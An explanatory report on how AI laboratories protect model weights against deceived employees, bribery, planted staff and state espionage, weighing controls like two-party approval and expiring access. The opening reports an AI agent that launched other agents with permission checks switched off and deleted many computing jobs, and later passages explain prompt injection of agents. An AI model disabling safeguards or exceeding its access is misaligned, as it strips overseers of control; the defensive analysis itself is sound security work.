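*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a later incident in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off. People noticed when one of these agents deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes it was trying to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because neither the employee's AI use nor the new agents were monitored. The company has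 since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, though its monitoring still doesn't cover everyone who uses such clusters.

An attacker who takes over an employee's account may also gain control of that employee's AI agents, which can search systems and run commands much faster than a person. The Twitter attackers had to read internal pages to learn how to navigate the company's systems. An agent that already works in the systems an attacker is targeting could make that step unnecessary.

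An attacker might also manipulate the agent directly. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, and an agent that reads them follows them as if they came from its user. This is close to social engineering, but the target is a machine. Anthropic argues that hijacking its agents must be difficult, because criminals would otherwise already be doing it on a large scale to get free use of the models, and nobody has found a significant operation of that kind. That is decent evidence against easy mass hijacking, but much weaker evidence about an attack that uses one carefully prepared document to target an agent on a particular cluster, because the attacker needs to succeed only once.

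### Are laboratory staff harder to fool?

Technical staff are more likely than a typical support worker to notice a strange web address, to understand why a caller shouldn't need a login code, and to know how to report an attempted attack.

The advantage has limits, because knowing what a relay attack is doesn't help someone who is busy and isn't thinking about it. Even at Cloudflare, three employees typed their passwords into the fake page.

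Researchers at AI laboratories are also easier to identify than Twitter's support staff were. The Twitter attackers needed a first victim's login before they could learn who had access to the support tools. Research papers often list their authors' names, employer and subject, so an outsider can reasonably guess who works on training or interpretability and may need the weights. Papers don't show who actually has access, but they reduce the number of people an attacker has to consider.

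Researchers also have good reasons to talk to strangers. A support worker might find it odd if a stranger asked them to open a file or join a call, but researchers hear from recruiters, conference organizers, students and possible collaborators, and may run other people's code as part of the job. An attacker can therefore use many pretexts besides a VPN problem, and a company can't simply forbid these contacts.

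Staff who are used to broad access may also see new restrictions as obstacles, since research goes faster when people can see each other's work. Anthropic has been moving away from broad internal access as it grows. Until July 2026, its policy entitled all staff with regular clearance to read the complete Risk Reports. Now the company has to share the full version with at least 200 employees, and the others get a version with small redactions.

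Technical skill doesn't prevent inattention either. In February 2026 Anthropic found that when its employees reviewed commands proposed by coding agents, even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant would probably get past them. This was probably because almost every earlier command had been harmless, so they had stopped expecting anything else. Most users also let routine commands and code changes go ahead without checking them. These are skilled people who know the systems well, but they could become just as careless about approving a colleague's request to use the weights if every earlier request had been genuine.

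## Who would try to steal model weights, and how do they differ from Twitter's attackers?

Graham Ivan Clark, the 17-year-old behind the attack on Twitter, wanted money quickly. He and a few others went from the first phone calls to a bitcoin scam in about a day. They did little to hide, and even posted pictures of Twitter's internal tool before the scam began.

A similar group might well trick someone at an AI laboratory into giving up a login, but it would struggle to make money from the weights. Attackers can spread a scam within minutes from a hijacked account with millions of followers, but they can't use a stolen model until they find the hardware to run it. The attackers with the most to gain from weights have more people, money and time than Clark had, and many of them would prefer that the laboratory never found out about the theft.

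### Criminals, competitors and states

The sizes below for criminal groups and states are the upper limits in RAND's definitions. The other entries are rough judgments based on what each kind of attacker wants.

| Attacker | Size of one operation | Patience | Secrecy | Possible uses of stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's attackers | A few people, little money | About a day | Advertised their access online | Selling a copy |
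| Criminal groups | Ten professionals, $1 million | Months | Hidden until they demand payment or sell | Ransom, sale, fraud and hacking |
| Competitors | Varies | Months or longer | Strong, since exposure would bring lawsuits | Saving training costs, improving their own models |
| States | 100 to 1,000 people, $10 million to $1 billion | A year to several years | Strong | Espionage, hacking, military use, help for national companies |

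RAND puts crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees in one class, because robust protection against any of them takes a similar investment. But these attackers would use a stolen model in different ways.

Criminals could threaten to publish the weights unless the developer paid. The developer would have little reason to pay, since the criminals couldn't prove they had deleted every copy. They could also sell the weights, or use the model for fraud and hacking without the developer monitoring them. They would need to stay hidden only until they had the weights.

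A competitor that stole a model's weights would save the cost of training. It could also study the weights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. Selling access to the stolen model would be risky, because customers or former employees might recognize it. It would be safer to keep the copy inside the company and train another model on its answers, which outsiders would find hard to trace.

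A state has more uses for a model and less to fear from a lawsuit. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each year carry out more than 100 operations of the smaller size in the table. They reuse their tools and infrastructure, so each further attack costs them much less than the total cost of developing it.

Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If a state stole a leading model's weights, outsiders might not hear about it for years, so the absence of a public case is weak evidence that none has happened. RAND mostly assumes that the attacking state is foreign. A laboratory would find it much harder to protect its weights if its own government used its domestic powers to take them.

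An intelligence service can be more patient than Twitter's attackers were, spending months getting to know one researcher before it asks for anything. The Twitter callers needed a story that would hold up for one phone call, and they could move on to the next employee if it failed.

The groups also trade with each other. Clark found buyers for hijacked Twitter accounts in online chats. Someone who had stolen a laboratory login but couldn't use it could likewise sell it to a criminal group or a state. RAND defines outsiders in the three weakest classes as starting with no access to the company, so an attacker who buys a login is more dangerous than its budget suggests.

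### How likely each attack is to work

Each feasibility score in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* represents a range of probabilities, from up to 20% for a 1 to more than 80% for a 5. These are the ranges for tricking employees, recruiting them and extending stolen access:

| Method | Amateurs | Opportunistic professionals | Crime syndicates and insiders | Standard state operations | Top-priority state operations |
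|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Expanding access after a break-in | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribes and cooperation | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Extortion | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Placing a job candidate | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

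Twitter's attackers probably belong in the first two columns. Across those two classes, the most promising methods on RAND's list are social engineering and attacks on out-of-date software, which scored equally high. Bribery and extortion become likely to succeed once attackers are as capable as a crime syndicate, and only states can realistically get their own candidate hired.

RAND counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker toward the weights, even if many obstacles remained, so these percentages are not the chances of stealing the weights. They also assume a victim with only basic defenses, so a laboratory that requires security keys should do better than the first row suggests.

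The estimate for a later step already accounts for whether the attacker could carry out the earlier ones and whether they would be willing to try, given the cost and risk. Multiplying the rows therefore does not give the chance of a longer attack.

In another respect the figures understate the danger, because each describes a single operation. If five groups of amateurs each had an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 97%.

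RAND scored each class by its most capable member for the method in question, so the 60–80% for bribery in the column for crime syndicates and insiders probably describes an organized criminal group better than a resentful employee acting alone. The scores also summarize the opinions of experts who largely agreed about digital attacks, including social engineering, but disagreed much more about human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planted employees.

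The estimates date from 2024, and RAND marked social engineering as a method that could change very rapidly. Since then, AI has made convincing messages and calls easier to produce. This probably helps the weaker attackers most, because the stronger ones already scored above 80%.

In May 2025, RAND consulted 20 experts for its follow-up study of algorithmic insights, the techniques behind AI models. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the experts who attended the study's workshop consistently called human intelligence the top threat. This finding doesn't apply directly to weights, because a recruited employee still has to copy the file.

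### Approaches to people around AI laboratories

On October 1, 2026, the security company Proofpoint described a phishing campaign by a group it calls TA419. Proofpoint linked TA419 to China based on the group's malware, servers and choice of targets. China has repeatedly denied US hacking allegations.

Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, reports that the group approached fewer than ten people. It focused on think tanks, universities and law firms, and on people who worked on AI regulation, export controls or national AI strategy. In February it wrote to a policy analyst, posing as a senior Anthropic employee and asking for feedback on the military use of Claude.

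From July, the attackers posed as Lynne Parker, a former senior technology official at the White House, and Caroline Crebo-Rediker, a former State Department economist. They invited experts to join an AI policy panel that didn't exist or to help with a Senate report on export controls. In later messages, they sent infected files or tried to get the recipient's password.

The attackers wanted access to the experts' email. *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that they also wanted access to the experts' cloud accounts. Proofpoint thought they were trying to learn how the US makes AI policy, not to steal technology. Stan's article mentions no account that they got into, and there is no sign that they came close to accessing any model weights.

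The campaign still matters to laboratories because the same method could work on their staff. Researchers routinely receive invitations to join panels, and a first message with no link or attachment gives a security filter little to detect. Such a small campaign also weakens one of the best defenses against phishing, warning everyone who receives the message. At Cloudflare, one security team could warn all the dozens of recipients, but a few experts at separate institutions have no shared security team.

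Proofpoint found that a Chinese-speaking group had emailed fewer than ten people connected to one "leading U.S.-based artificial intelligence organization" in May 2024, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024). The group used AI-themed emails to try to install a trojan, which is malicious software disguised as something harmless. Axios reported the attack while it was still under way, so its article is weak evidence of what, if anything, the group obtained.

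Some people try to get into AI labs by applying for jobs under false identities. In the filing for its share offering in fall 2026, Anthropic said that this had happened there and that it expected more attempts (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). These attempts had already occurred, whereas many of the dangers companies list in such filings are hypothetical and included partly to protect against lawsuits. In the quoted statement, Anthropic doesn't say that any of these applicants got a job or took anything.

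It also doesn't identify them. A false name doesn't prove that an applicant is after secrets. North Korean IT workers, for example, have used false identities to get remote jobs at many US companies, largely to earn money for their government.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder hidden in an executive conference room, plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. On October 9, the authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. OpenAI fired him.

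ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) sets out the allegations in the criminal complaint. Cameras had recorded Alfozan, an engineer with no authority to use the room, near it about six times in September. A camera that OpenAI then put in the room recorded Alfozan checking behind the television. The complaint also mentions searches for information about meeting rooms and calendars, and a second recording device in a bag Alfozan had left in another room. It doesn't explain what the recordings were for.

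*Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Alfozan, a Saudi national, has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording conversations. The trial is due to start on January 20, 2027. Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with espionage, but they said in October that the engineer had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family.

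The defense says the espionage theory has not held up. In its request for release, it said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrong to assume the investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

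If the allegations are true, the target was conversations among OpenAI's executives. The company said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. A recorder in a meeting room could still pick up research plans or reveal who has access to what, which would help someone plan a later theft.

### Bribery

Twitter's attackers phoned employees and tricked them into helping. A better-funded attacker can recruit an employee, who then logs in with a genuine security key from an approved laptop.

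Muhammad Fahd bribed employees at an AT&T call center in Washington State to unlock phones so that their owners could leave AT&T's network. When AT&T changed its systems, he paid employees to install malicious software and hardware on the company's network, which let the scheme continue from abroad. The scheme ran from 2012 to 2017 and unlocked nearly two million phones. Fahd pleaded guilty in a US court, and a judge sentenced him to 12 years in prison in 2021.

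Bribing employees differs from deceiving them, as Twitter's attackers did, mainly in how long the attack can last. A deceived employee may become suspicious and report the call, but a bribed employee has a reason to hide the attack and can help again when the company changes its defenses. Criminals with a budget of $1 million might find few well-paid laboratory researchers willing to risk a career and prison for a share of it. They could instead approach lower-paid contractors or technicians with useful access.

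### Insiders who start on their own

Some thieves are employees. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Over about a year, Ding had uploaded confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers to a personal account while working on business ventures in China.

Ding took documents rather than weights. Prosecutors said Ding pasted material into a notes program and converted it into new files, which helped the copying escape notice. That would not work for a weight file that takes up terabytes. But the case shows how patience can help an insider. Ding could take a little at a time and keep coming to work, while Twitter's attackers had to rush because the company would soon lock them out.

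### Blackmail and pressure on relatives

Someone who would refuse a bribe may still give in to a threat. An attacker might threaten to expose an affair, a debt or a crime, and might have set up the situation deliberately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list seduction alongside bribery and extortion. They also include elicitation, in which someone draws out information through seemingly ordinary conversation, and the risk from former employees, who leave with what they know.

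A state can also threaten people the laboratory cannot protect. Suppose a researcher's parents live in a country whose security service wants a model. The service could threaten them with job loss, a travel ban or worse, without anyone approaching the researcher at work. A criminal group could threaten relatives too, but a government can use its country's police and courts to do so. In its share-offering filing, Anthropic warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join.

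An employee who gives in to such a threat counts as a malicious insider but is also a victim. A laboratory that treats them only as a suspect gives them a reason to hide the threat, just as punishing people who fall for phishing exercises discourages reporting. The laboratory is more likely to hear about a threat in time if employees can report it without losing their jobs and can get legal help or protection.

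### Planting an employee

Placing a candidate takes longer than the other methods. The person has to pass the interviews, do the job well enough to keep it, and then wait for a role with access to something valuable. Many would never get such a role, since most laboratory employees can't access the weights. This may be why RAND's experts gave even crime syndicates at most a 20% chance of success, although getting hired under a false name is not especially rare.

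A state can wait, and can plant several people in case some fail. It can also send someone with a real name, genuine qualifications and a clean record, whom an identity check would not catch. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say such people remain hard to detect. They recommend dividing sensitive research into separate compartments, so that a planted employee can see only one part of it.

### What laboratories say they do about it

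Constantin summarizes a November 2026 Financial Times report on AI laboratories' precautions against espionage. OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency. OpenAI also separates public meeting rooms from private ones and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and tented areas.

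Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. It told the newspaper that it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA. Meta's Superintelligence Lab works in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

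People who have worked in intelligence know how foreign services recruit, so these hires make sense. But the companies benefit from describing their security as strict, and the number of former intelligence staff they employ doesn't measure how many thefts those hires prevent.

Vetting also does little against the kind of attack Twitter suffered. A background check on the four deceived employees would probably have found nothing relevant. Monitoring is more useful against both deceived and dishonest employees, because stolen logins and deliberate misuse may both produce unusual activity.

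### What vetting and monitoring cost employees

Stronger protection against insiders intrudes further into employees' lives. In the scale that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose for algorithmic insights, level 3 includes screening new employees, spot checks and software that learns how people normally behave and flags departures from it. Level 4, which should stop most standard operations by states, adds:

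- surveillance for signs of insider risk;
- strict rules on international travel;
- a duty to report personal relationships;
- reviews of publications and rules on social media;
- remote work only from approved, fixed places;
- mandatory vacations and job rotation, so that someone else can notice irregularities;
- checks when people leave secure areas.

The researchers acknowledge that these measures restrict employees' personal activities. They designed the levels to protect techniques that people carry in their heads, and say that protecting a central file requires fewer restrictions on daily work. Limiting who can copy the weights could therefore spare employees some of this intrusion, but a laboratory that also wants to protect its techniques will have less room to relax the restrictions.

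Monitoring also flags honest people. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 employees, one of whom is planning a theft. Its software has a 90% chance of flagging the thief and a 2% chance of flagging each of the others. The software will flag about 20 innocent people, so a flagged employee has only about a 4% chance of being the thief. Investigators may be able to clear most of the innocent people quickly, but an investigation can still harm someone's reputation or delay a promotion.

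The same software could expose employees who contact a regulator or journalist about safety problems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection at level 2, before most of the heavier monitoring begins. This order makes sense because employees who expect the company to treat any outside contact as a possible leak may stop raising concerns.

### Suspicion by nationality

States can put pressure on employees' relatives, but a laboratory that distrusted everyone from a rival country would be unfair to nearly all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 employees from a certain country were working for its government, compared with one in 10,000 of everyone else. Employees from that country would then be ten times as likely to be spies, but a laboratory that excluded them all would turn away 999 honest people for each spy.

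It would also miss spies of other nationalities, whom a foreign service could recruit with money or threats. People with family in an authoritarian country are often the first to recognize pressure from its government, but they are less likely to report it to an employer that already suspects them.

In 2018 the US Justice Department started the China Initiative to prosecute Chinese economic espionage. It ended the program in 2022, after critics said it had produced weak cases against academics and cast suspicion on people of Chinese descent. The department continued to prosecute espionage for China and later brought the case against Ding.

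The OpenAI case shows how nationality can affect someone who hasn't been convicted. Prosecutors argued that Alfozan might flee, citing "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", but on November 24 a judge allowed release on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* says the judge cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government. The charge of recording conversations doesn't depend on the spying claim, and the alleged conduct would be just as serious if the engineer were American.

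Laboratories also have a practical reason to avoid blanket suspicion of foreign staff, because they depend on researchers from abroad. In its IPO filing, Anthropic named immigration limits as a possible constraint on hiring technical staff, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026). It would be fairer to apply the same vetting and monitoring to everyone who can access the weights. Investigators could still consider a particular person's foreign ties, such as an undisclosed payment from a government, without treating nationality as evidence. Employees should also be able to see and challenge the findings against them, unless that would expose an active investigation.

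## What stops one deceived employee from opening the way to the weights?

At Twitter, one valid login to the support tools was enough to take over an account. The attackers could move from one famous account to the next without needing anyone else's approval for any of them.

A laboratory can make a stolen login much less useful by requiring a colleague's approval, closing access when a job is finished, accepting logins only from its own laptops, and letting researchers run experiments on the weights without giving them the file. These controls still work when a caller completely deceives an employee, though each leaves the attacker some other route.

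### Where each control would have interrupted the Twitter attack

| What the attackers did | Control | What they would have needed instead |
|---|---|---|
| Logged in to the VPN with a captured login | Approved devices | Control of an employee's work laptop |
| Read internal pages on how to reach other applications | Limits on internal information | Another source for the names and procedures |
| Called employees who had access to the support tools | Least privilege and time-limited access | One of a few people with access at that moment |
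| Changed an account's email address or password | Two-party authorization | A second employee's approval |
| Repeated this on one account after another | Separate approval for each account | A new approval every time |

The table omits software allowlisting, which lets only approved programs run on a company's computers, because it would probably have made no difference at Twitter. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the attackers ran programs on employees' machines. Allowlisting matters more to a laboratory that already checks devices, because attackers then have a reason to target an employee's laptop.

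Twitter could hardly have required a second approval for every password reset, since its support staff handled them all day. But it could have required one for prominent accounts, much as it apparently already checked data downloads by hand. The problem is easier for an AI laboratory, because far fewer people should need direct access to the weights, and they should need it less often.

### A request for access to the weights

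Anthropic described its system of two-party authorization in May 2025. Suppose Dana, a researcher at a laboratory with a similar system, needs to work on a model's weights for an afternoon:

1. Dana logs in with a physical security key.
2. Dana writes a justification, for instance naming the model and the experiment.
3. A second person reads the request and approves or refuses it there and then.
4. If they approve, the system opens access for a limited period.
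5. When the period ends, access closes automatically.

The timing of the third step matters because a manager who approved Dana's access last year can't know that a stranger is using it today, while someone who gets the request now can check with Dana.

Anthropic also expected to have less to monitor, because fewer permissions would be open at any one time. When it announced the new protections, Anthropic described two-party authorization as a practice it took from other security-conscious organizations.

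The description leaves out how long access lasts, who may approve it and what a justification must contain. Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* gives the control one sentence, with a footnote partly redacted for public safety. The company's next Risk Report listed the same ten security controls but redacted caveats on six of them without saying which six, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether this control has exceptions.

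If an attacker has stolen Dana's login, the approver can find out by calling Dana on a number from the company directory and asking, "Did you send this?" The approver doesn't need to judge whether the experiment makes sense. Dana will say no, unless the attacker has prepared for the call, perhaps by telling Dana that IT is renewing everyone's access and a colleague will ring to confirm. A malicious insider would say yes, so to catch one the approver has to examine the justification for the request.

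### How much a second person helps

Suppose the 20 employees from the earlier example can all request access, and a second person who must approve each request wrongly passes 10% of false ones. Attackers who phone the employees have a 64% chance of capturing at least one login. Their chance of capturing a login and getting a single false request approved is 0.64 × 0.10, or about 6%, which is a tenth of their chance without the approver.

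But attackers may be able to ask more than once. If an approver accepts each false request with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k requests succeeds is 0.64 × [1 − (1 − q)^k].

| Share of false requests that approvers pass | 1 request | 5 requests | 10 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 26% | 42% |
| 30% | 19% | 53% | 62% |
| 50% | 32% | 62% | 64% |

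The attackers' chance of success can't exceed 64%, because they still need a login. But approvers who pass half of all false requests provide almost no protection by the fifth attempt, and even fairly careful approvers provide much less than they did at first.

A laboratory can prevent this by having its security team suspend the account and call its owner after the first refusal. The attackers then can't try another approver, so their chance of success stays near 6%.

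The calculation so far assumes that the approver may be careless but still controls their own login. In a small team, though, the same people may both make and approve requests, so attackers who capture two logins can approve their own request. If each of 20 people has a 5% chance of losing their login to the attackers, the probability that at least two do is 1 − 0.95^20 − 20 × 0.05 × 0.95^19, or about 26%. The attackers capture exactly one login in another 38% of cases, and an honest approver then approves their request a tenth of the time. Their total chance of success is about 30%, five times the original estimate.

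Most of that 30% comes from the second stolen login, so approvers' logins need to be as well protected as requesters'. In its 2025 description, Anthropic requires a security key from the requester but doesn't specify what the approver uses, although it also lists hardware keys among its general access controls. Even if the approver uses a key, a caller could still pose as the requester and persuade the approver to accept the request.

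### Do approvers read the requests?

The 10% figure is an assumption, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives an actual figure in describing its approval system. Evidence from similar kinds of review is discouraging. Anthropic's staff checked AI agents' commands too lightly, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case. Automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks for the company's models, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the faulty tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

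A colleague's request to open the weights should get more attention than a routine command, but almost all the requests approvers see would still be genuine. If one request in 10,000 were false, an approver who handled ten every working day would see a false one about once every four years.

*Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in a Google book on building secure systems, warns that audits can become "rubber stamps" unless the company's culture supports them. This warning is about reviews of past actions, but the chapter's advice on choosing a reviewer also applies to approvals. The reviewer has to understand the action and why someone would need it, so they will usually be a teammate or a manager. A teammate can notice when a coworker keeps opening something they don't need, but may also be a friend who doesn't want to make trouble.

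Google's teams review their own members' use of emergency access. A central group looks for outside intruders, because each team might see only one or two odd events and miss the connection. An attacker who moves from one deceived employee to the next, as at Twitter, would leave odd events spread across teams in this way.

Google also links sensitive actions to a bug, ticket or customer case number, so software can check whether the data an employee opened belongs to the customer who asked for help. Twitter's contractors got around a similar safeguard by making up help requests. A ticket is better evidence if someone other than the employee seeking access created it.

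Approvers can also judge a request better if they know exactly what they are approving. Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval* describes a system for the company's data platform that intercepts a protected command and asks the user for a business justification. After the approvers agree, the user has three days to run exactly the same command. An attacker who took over the account during those three days could run that command but couldn't substitute another. By contrast, someone who approves an hour of command-line access is agreeing to whatever the requester, or an attacker, does in that hour.

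A laboratory could help its approvers stay attentive by sending them fewer requests. Anthropic does something similar when it monitors its coding agents. In early 2026 the monitoring raised about 10,000 warnings a week. Other software filtered and summarized them, and a researcher read about 20 of the transcripts. The laboratory could also mix occasional fake requests with the real ones, to measure how many fakes the approvers let through and to give them a reason to expect one.

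### Least privilege and access that expires

Least privilege means giving people only the permissions their work requires. RAND expects a simple form of it even at SL1, where a company assigns permissions by broad roles such as engineering or human resources. At SL2, the security team tracks who has access to what and frequently removes permissions people no longer need.

Barrett and colleagues recommend sorting data by how much harm its misuse could do. In their example, anyone in the company can read the lowest class, groups with a business purpose can read the middle one, and nobody has permanent access to the highest. Model weights belong in the highest class.

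Suppose 100 researchers each need direct access to weights for five hours a week. If their access is permanent, attackers can use a captured login from any of them at any hour. If each researcher has access only for those five hours, an average of about three people have it at any moment (100 × 5 ÷ 168). Attackers then have to capture a login from one of those three, request access themselves, or hold a captured login until its owner next gets access. Anthropic makes waiting harder by requiring users of privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour.

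A program can't be deceived over the phone, but an attacker who is already inside may be able to use its account credentials. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had reduced the number of both human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data, but it didn't say how many remained.

Least privilege also applies to what a permission lets someone do. Google has been replacing engineers' direct access to its live systems with tools that make specific, predictable changes. Barrett and colleagues favor small tools with one function each because a general command line is hard to restrict. It is also hard to audit, since a record that someone opened a session doesn't show what they did in it. Small tools are not enough when one of their functions is too powerful. Twitter's support tools had set functions, but one of them was changing an account's email address.

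### Approved devices and approved software

Anthropic allows only company-managed devices to log in to systems containing weights. An attacker must therefore steal a company laptop or get malicious software onto one, which the fake page sent to Cloudflare's employees was designed to do.

Allowlisting defends against malicious software by blocking every program the company hasn't approved, including those nobody has seen before. Antivirus programs, by contrast, look for software known to be harmful. In 2025, Anthropic claimed only that its allowlist and monitoring software together block "less sophisticated malware" on its devices.

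An allowlist doesn't check whether an approved program is doing what its user wants, so an attacker who controls an approved browser or command line may not need to install anything else. Researchers also write new code every day, and a company can't approve each script in advance without stopping their work. Laboratories can be stricter on the machines that hold weights, because those machines run a narrower range of software than a researcher's laptop.

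### Using the weights without copying them

Even an attacker who passes every check will struggle to steal the weights if the account can't read the file. RAND calls for such an arrangement from SL3 upward and suggests three forms of it:

- **Approved functions.** Researchers can use only functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. For ordinary use, the system accepts text and returns text. For fine-tuning, one function runs inputs through the model and returns the results of its last layer, and another works backward to show how changing the inputs would change those results.
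- **A closed environment.** Researchers can run any code they like next to the weights, but a strict egress limit allows only a trickle of data to leave.
- **An isolated room.** Researchers can work freely on a computer with no network connection or working ports, and guards keep storage devices from entering or leaving.

RAND warns that certifying the functions requires more than checking that their code doesn't copy the weights directly. If a function returned just one weight per call, a user could call it repeatedly until they had the whole file.

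RAND also recommends limiting how many people can use the riskier options. No more than 100 people should have access to the closed environment, no more than 50 to the isolated network, and no more than 20 should be able to copy the weights. Each full copy should require approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. A caller who deceived one of the 20 would still need that group's approval.

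These restrictions affect interpretability research most. RAND acknowledges that much existing work, including popular debugging and interpretability software, requires full access to the weights and fits none of the three options. Researchers would have to rewrite their tools or move to the isolated room. RAND considers the room promising for flexible work but expensive and hard to scale.

### What an intruder can read

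Twitter's attackers used internal pages as a guide. At an AI laboratory, the equivalent pages might be instructions for requesting access to a cluster, a list of approvers or an on-call schedule. The laboratory may not think to protect these pages because they don't contain weights.

Employees need to know how to ask for access, but software can send each request to the right person without publishing a list of approvers. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes an internal service, AccessManager, that passes each request to approvers defined by the company's policies. A laboratory using such a service could give employees a request form that doesn't name the approvers.

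A laboratory could also set traps, such as a page that appears to explain how to download weights. No employee would have a reason to open it, so it could alert the security team when somebody does. Anthropic says it uses decoys of this kind, known as honeypots, and RAND calls for them at SL3. Barrett and colleagues note that a company may not want many of its own staff to know how they work.

Hiding information only slows an attacker down. An attacker can infer who works on what from research papers, and can call an employee and ask in a friendly way who approves their requests. Secrecy also makes it harder for new employees to learn which requests are normal, so they may be easier to fool. It makes sense to restrict the lists and instructions for the most sensitive systems and leave ordinary documentation open.

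### Delay, emergencies and slower research

Approvals take time. If 100 researchers each made two requests a week and waited half an hour for each, they would spend 100 hours a week waiting, equal to two and a half full-time jobs. They could do other work while they waited, but interrupting an experiment may do more harm than the wait. At SL3, RAND adds a review by security staff before any sensitive action and accepts that this may cause significant delay.

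In an emergency, such as a system failing at night while the only approver is asleep, engineers need some way in. Many companies have "breakglass" access, named after fire alarms behind glass, which bypasses the normal permission checks entirely. A social engineer would also ask for this access, since a caller can invent an emergency more easily than a convincing experiment that requires the weights.

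Google's teams can review each use of breakglass (emergency) access at a weekly meeting. Barrett and colleagues say the company should build a safer tool for any task that repeatedly requires such access. A later review can't recover stolen weights, so a laboratory's emergency access should let engineers restart a system but not copy the weights. RAND also says nobody should be able to get around two-party authorization with a "force" option or by opening files directly. In 2025 Anthropic said it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls.

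Inconvenient controls can also make a company less secure. Barrett and colleagues warn that engineers without a good place to test their work will bypass the rules and test it on live systems. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, made a similar point when quoted in VentureBeat in 2023. He wanted researchers to feel that security staff were helping them succeed while protecting the weights.

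Designers try to apply the strictest rules only to the few things that need them. They can also automate some of the checking. Anthropic, for example, uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files, which leaves people more time for important changes. But attackers who learn what the model tends to accept can write changes to suit it.

Building the controls also takes staff away from other projects. In spring 2026, Anthropic put security ahead of other work, including research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work.

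OpenAI accepted delays too. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models meant for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI did this mainly to contain its own models, and Anthropic's effort covered much more than access to weights, so neither case shows how much two-party authorization slows work. Both show that laboratories will give up some speed for security when they consider the danger serious enough.

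### What developers disclose

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logging among the protections for the company's unreleased weights. It also says that only authorized staff can use the interfaces to a model's parameters, and that OpenAI limits the rate of access and regularly reviews permissions. OpenAI's earlier account of AccessManager said that permissions for sensitive resources expire. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* mentions further detection controls that OpenAI chose not to describe.

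| Control | Lowest RAND level | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | SL1 | Yes | Yes |
| Security keys for reaching weights | SL2 | Yes | Multi-factor login, type not stated |
| Two-party authorization | SL3 | Yes | Yes |
| No permanent access | SL3 | Approved requests expire, but some accounts may keep standing access | Permissions expire |
| Interfaces that make copying difficult | SL3 | Planned in 2024 | Restricted interfaces, but no detail on copying |
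| Strict software allowlisting | SL4 | Yes, on employees' devices | Not listed |

OpenAI says its list is not exhaustive, so a control missing from it may still exist. RAND's detailed requirements apply the two-party rule to changes in sensitive code and to full copies of the weights, while Anthropic and OpenAI describe it as applying to requests for access to the weights.

Meta has said less. According to VentureBeat, it committed in 2023 to giving access to its unreleased frontier weights only to people "whose job function requires" it. This is a promise of least privilege, with no indication of who decides what a job requires or whether the access expires.

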